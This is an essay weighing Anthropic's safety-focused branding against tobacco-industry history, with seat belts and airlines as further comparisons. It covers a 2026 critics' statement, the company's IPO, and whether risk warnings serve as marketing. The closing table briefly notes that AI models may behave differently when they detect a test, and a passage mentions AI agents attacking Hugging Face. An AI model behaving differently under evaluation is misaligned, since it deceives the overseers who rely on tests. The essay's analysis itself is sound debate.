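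Safety funders had backed a frontier lab before Anthropic, though. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Moskovitz funds, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, four years before Anthropic was founded.

Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that the company's stock market listing has made many effective altruists extremely rich. Anthropic is valued at about $1 trillion, so each 1% that its owners give away is worth $10 billion, more than ten times what Philip Morris International pledged to its Foundation. Some of that money will probably go to groups that study or criticise AI labs, and those groups may become reluctant to attack Anthropic even if no donor asks them to hold back.

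There is no known Anthropic memo like Slavitt's, and the company may never have wanted to divide the industry's critics. But it could divide them without meaning to, because people hesitate to criticise their friends, former colleagues and donors.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Despite that reluctance, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its safety brand to attract investors, staff and the public after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of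 the greater good".

About 430 people had signed by the following evening (Frank (2026), *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and the organisers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #86*). The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf also signed. OpenAI's agents, not Anthropic's, had attacked his company that summer.

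The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement disagree about nearly everything else in AI. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 call for a pause, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, also notes open-source advocates and AI ethicists among the signatories. Philip Morris had hoped to divide its critics, but Anthropic's safety brand led some critics with very different views to oppose it together.

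They may not agree on a remedy. Verdon would presumably object if a government stopped Anthropic by stopping everyone, which is roughly what Tegmark wants. Some signatories also have a stake in the outcome. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised the company.

The charges vary in strength. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause alone, but it announced the change in a new version of its policy, so "quietly" is an exaggeration. Its draft federal bill supports the lobbying charge better than its backing of SB 53 does. Every frontier lab is racing, so the complaint specific to Anthropic is about branding. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US and signed the Statement, makes that complaint in *Anthropic delenda est*. Elmore argues that Anthropic does the same harm as other labs and also spreads the idea that superintelligence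 can be safe if the right company builds it.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the Statement directly. Ten days later, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained "true to our vision" of AI that puts safety and people first. Amodei announced the training delay two days after that. He did not present it as a response to the Statement, and planning it probably took longer than twelve days.

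The safety brand did not put investors off. Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private sale brought in another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start. The brand may have helped the sale, but so did revenue that had more than tripled in a few months, and SpaceX had set the previous record without such a brand.

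### Warnings as marketing

The legitimacy argument depends on a careful company making its industry look better, but a company that keeps saying its product could kill everyone might make it look worse.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks warnings about existential risk help the industry. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence on cancer by asking for more research. In Kayser-Bril's view, AI companies instead talk about future catastrophes, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and the companies look like the only people able to control what they have built.

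Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Official documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, and by September the president of the European Commission had repeated it and praised voluntary rules. However, the Center for AI Safety organised the warning, so it is unlikely to have been written for Anthropic's benefit.

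The history of the EU's AI Act also counts against this theory. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. The version that passed in 2024 requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Talk of catastrophe probably helped bring in those duties, whatever the companies hoped for.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such talk distracts the public. Their three experiments, published in 2025, involved 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who read about AI wiping out humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments can't show whether lawmakers, who have limited time, react the same way.

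Amodei uses the cigarette companies to make the opposite point. In a November 2025 interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, he said that AI companies that stayed silent about the dangers could end up like cigarette or opioid makers, which knew about the risks and did not talk about them. Silence made cigarettes deadlier because smokers lacked information that the companies had. But speaking up is not enough, since Philip Morris eventually admitted that smoking causes cancer and has kept selling cigarettes. A warning in a share prospectus is even weaker evidence of conscience, because it also protects the company if investors later sue.

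Some of Anthropic's critics think it warns too little. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the Statement, complains under his forum name, So8res, about a television interview in September 2026. The interviewer asked Amodei whether he really believed AI could kill everyone. By Soares' account, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

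Franker warnings have lost the company sympathy. After Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning that month, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded with an essay titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Newport treated the statement as a threat because it came from someone helping to build what he was warning about.

Polls show that Americans distrust AI. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Gioino thinks Amodei's warnings are partly to blame, and compares them with the advertising of airlines, which had learned by the 1930s to avoid anything that might remind passengers of a crash.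 Amodei blames the AI industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases.

Older polls don't settle this. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Those eight months included the extinction warning and ChatGPT's rapid spread, so either could explain the rise. The figure then stayed at about 50% until 2025, while Amodei and others kept warning. If warnings were the main cause, concern would probably have kept rising.

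Gioino notes that Americans use AI more each year even though they trust it little. A company's warnings could therefore make its industry less respected without making it smaller.

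## How far the tobacco evidence applies to AI

People at Anthropic have made the tobacco comparison themselves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, they aimed it at OpenAI. A critic could aim it at Anthropic too, and the argument would go like this:

1. Cigarette companies and frontier labs both compete to sell something dangerous, and both know more about the danger than outsiders do.
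2. Under those conditions, the cigarette companies' safer products did less good than promised and sometimes protected the cigarette trade.
3. So a safety-branded AI lab will probably do less good than it promises too, and may prolong the race it warns about.

The first step is mostly true. The second is less certain, because low-tar cigarettes failed but heated tobacco replaced a lot of smoking in Japan. The third follows only if the features the two industries share caused the tobacco results, and if nothing about AI would change those results. AI differs from tobacco in at least six ways that could matter.

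### One smoker or everyone

Smoking mostly harms the smoker. The WHO estimates that second-hand smoke kills more than a million people a year, but that harm also shrinks as people smoke less. Each smoker who switches to something much safer therefore reduces the total harm, whatever other smokers do.

An AI disaster could come from any lab and strike everyone. Suppose three careless labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Adding a more careful lab with a 5% chance raises the total to 30.7%, and even adding a perfectly safe lab would leave the total at 27.1%.

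A cigarette company that moved 90% of smokers to a product half as harmful would cut total harm by 45%. But a safety-branded AI lab with 90% of the customers might not reduce the risk of disaster at all if its three competitors kept training frontier models.

This favours Anthropic's critics, but on the same numbers a careful lab could make up for the risk it adds. If its example led the other three labs to cut their risk from 10% each to below about 8.5%, the world would be safer than before it arrived. That is a modest improvement, but the calculation leaves out racing pressure and assumes that accidents are independent. Labs use similar methods and may fail for the same reasons, in which case one more lab adds less risk.

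Amodei also argues that carefully built AI may be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Tobacco has no equivalent, since one person's use of snus doesn't protect another from the cigarettes he smokes. Carefully built AI offers a real advantage here if defenders get the strongest models first, as they did with Mythos, and attackers don't catch up soon afterwards.

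For everyday harms such as fraud, market share matters in AI much as it does in tobacco.

### More like a filter than like snus

A smoker who switches to snus stops inhaling smoke, but a business that switches from ChatGPT to Claude is still using a frontier model. Anthropic is still building the technology it warns about, which it calls "a calculated bet" in a statement quoted by Lawfare.

The closest tobacco product to Claude is therefore a filtered cigarette, an ordinary cigarette with a safeguard added. The comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic because filters have a much worse record than snus. Smokers undid much of the benefit of filters by puffing harder. Businesses could do something similar with a well-behaved model by giving it more passwords, longer tasks and less supervision. They might still keep some of the benefit, as drivers of safer cars did.

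### What the company has to protect

Unlike Philip Morris International, Anthropic had no old business to protect when it started. This is in its favour, and it makes JUUL and Liggett better comparisons, though neither is very reassuring. JUUL had no old business to protect either, and it still sold nicotine to teenagers. Liggett could break with its industry partly because it was so small, as Anthropic was in 2021 but no longer is.

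New companies can also be less safe than they intend to be. *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage's review of airline economics, describes how an inexperienced airline can spend too little on preventing accidents without realising it. The jet airlines that entered the American market in the early 1980s were not noticeably less safe than established ones, but those that entered in the early 1990s were. Anthropic's founders had already built large models at OpenAI, so their inexperience is less of a worry.

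A new company can take on the interests of established companies that invest in it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, includes a critic's charge that Anthropic opposed rules on checking customers' identities because of Amazon's interests. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents out computing power. Anthropic may have had other reasons, but it now has interests to protect.

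### Benefits worth having

Cigarettes do little for smokers except satisfy a craving that smoking created, whereas AI can write software, help scientists and perhaps speed up the search for cures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if they are badly made. He wants frontier models to pass safety tests as aircraft do. He adds that the most powerful models may soon be more like nuclear materials, and that governments might then need stricter rules.

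If the comparison with cars and drugs is right, the break-even formula sets too strict a test for Anthropic because it counts any growth in use only as added harm. That is roughly fair for nicotine but not for a tool that also does good. The tobacco campaigners' goal of phasing out the product doesn't apply well to AI either.

Anthropic deserves credit only for benefits that people would not have had without it. If its model leads to a medical discovery that another lab's model would have led to three months later, Anthropic's contribution is that people get the discovery three months sooner. Large benefits also attract investment, which makes the AI race hard to slow.

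### Time to learn

Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, and the delay helped cigarette companies deny the danger. Congress didn't give the FDA power over tobacco until 45 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Millions of people died in the meantime, but governments could still learn from the deaths and change the rules.

Unlike tobacco, AI may not leave time to correct the mistake of trusting the wrong company. Amodei writes that in the years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Anthropic's own promise to pause lasted 29 months. This difference supports the case for adopting binding rules early.

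Smaller AI failures show up quickly, unlike lung cancer, so people can respond to them sooner. Amodei was responding to the attack on Hugging Face within about two months.

### Copying a safety method

A cigarette company that wanted to copy a rival's safer product might need new machinery and a patent licence, while an AI lab can read about a new training method and try it within weeks. This difference helps the case for Anthropic most, because much of that case depends on improving its rivals.

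AI labs also have less to fear than Liggett did from admitting that their product is dangerous, because the leading ones have already said so. By contrast, Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear power industry has always played down the risk of a catastrophe.

A safeguard that is free to copy may still be expensive to use if it needs a lot of computing power or drives customers away.

### Seat belts and airlines

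Car companies faced a similar choice in the 1950s. Ford made safety a main selling point of its 1956 models, at the urging of Robert McNamara, who ran its Ford division. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. Every car came with stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel, and customers could pay extra for seat belts. General Motors, the market leader, had said it would not offer belts, but by late 1955 it did.

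This looks like a race to the top, except that some of the copies were bad. Consumers Union, a product-testing group, tried 39 brands of seat belt in early 1956 and rejected 26, including belts that buyers could order with General Motors' Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Seat belts had no common standard at first, partly because a trade association that General Motors dominated had opposed an early attempt to write one.

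Ford began to drop the safety theme in January 1956, and its executives blamed poor sales. "Safety doesn't sell" became a common belief in the industry, but Ronan's figures don't support it. Ford's sales fell by 25.5% that year, slightly less than the 26.6% fall across the whole industry. Between 11% and 14% of Ford's customers ordered belts, depending on the source, and the company couldn't get enough buckles to meet demand.

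Ralph Nader and other critics said General Motors had pressed Ford to stop, because talk of crashes put people off cars in general. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) notes that people still debate the reasons. If Nader was right, the pressure resembles the threat Philip Morris allegedly made to Liggett.

Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and caused 200,000 deaths. That is surely too high, because Ronan assumes nearly everyone would otherwise have had belts and worn them, even though most of Ford's customers chose not to buy them.

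Volvo had more lasting success. In 1959 it introduced a three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. By 1963 it was fitting front belts in all its cars, and it let other companies use the design free, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* says other carmakers adopted it quickly. American companies seem to have been slower. When the United States began requiring lap and shoulder belts in front seats in 1968, many carmakers installed two separate belts instead of three-point belts, according to the motoring club AAA Northeast.

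The Henry Ford's *Buckling Up* recounts that many people then refused to wear seat belts. In the early 1980s, only about one American driver in seven wore one. States began to require belt use in 1984, and more than 90% of people in front seats now buckle up. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* claims that Bohlin's design has saved many hundreds of thousands of lives. Even if that is right, laws deserve much of the credit.

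Volvo's example supports Anthropic's practice of publishing safety methods, but not its claim that it needs to be at the frontier, since Volvo was a small carmaker. The comparison is inexact because some AI safety methods also make models more useful, so publishing them could help rivals build more dangerous models. Volvo could give away its seat belt without that risk because a belt doesn't make a car faster. A belt also protects its wearer even if other carmakers refuse to fit one, so slow adoption still saved lives, whereas one AI lab that refuses to adopt safety methods could be enough to cause a disaster.

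Airlines became very safe without a safety-branded competitor. Savage finds that mainstream American airlines have statistically indistinguishable safety records and rarely advertise safety. A spokesman for American Airlines said of safety in The Holmes Report's *Fear of Flying* (1989), "you do it; you don't talk about it". Passengers can't tell a very careful airline from an average one, so they won't pay more to fly with the careful one.

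A crash also hurts the airline's rivals. In a Taiwanese study that Savage cites, an airline lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months after a crash, and the other airlines temporarily lost 5%. AI labs may have a similar reason to care about one another's accidents. But airlines must also meet a minimum safety standard before they can fly, and frontier labs face no requirement as strict.

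### Which evidence carries over

The tobacco record is a better guide to how companies behave than to how an AI disaster might happen.

| Mechanism | Does the tobacco evidence carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial tests make a product look safer than it is | Well | Smokers didn't puff like the testing machine, and AI models may behave differently when they detect a test |
| Rivals copy the visible part of a safety measure | Well | Cigarette makers lowered machine readings, and labs copied the format of scaling policies but not the promise to stop |
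| The company shapes public rules in its own favour | Well | In both industries, lawmakers depend on companies that know more than they do |
| Customers switch to the safer product | Partly for everyday harms, hardly for a disaster | One careless lab could cause a disaster however few customers it has |
| Useful safety methods spread to rivals | Partly | Labs can copy methods more cheaply and have less to fear in court, but running the safeguards still costs them money |
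| A small company breaks with its industry | Partly | Anthropic once had as little to lose as Liggett, but no longer does |
| A careful company makes the industry respectable | Partly | Cigarette companies denied the danger for decades, while AI labs talk about it constantly |
| One more competitor speeds up the industry | Hardly | Cigarettes don't help build better cigarettes, so the evidence has to come from race models and the labs' own conduct |
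| Governments correct their mistakes later | Hardly | Tobacco gave them decades to do so, and AI may not |
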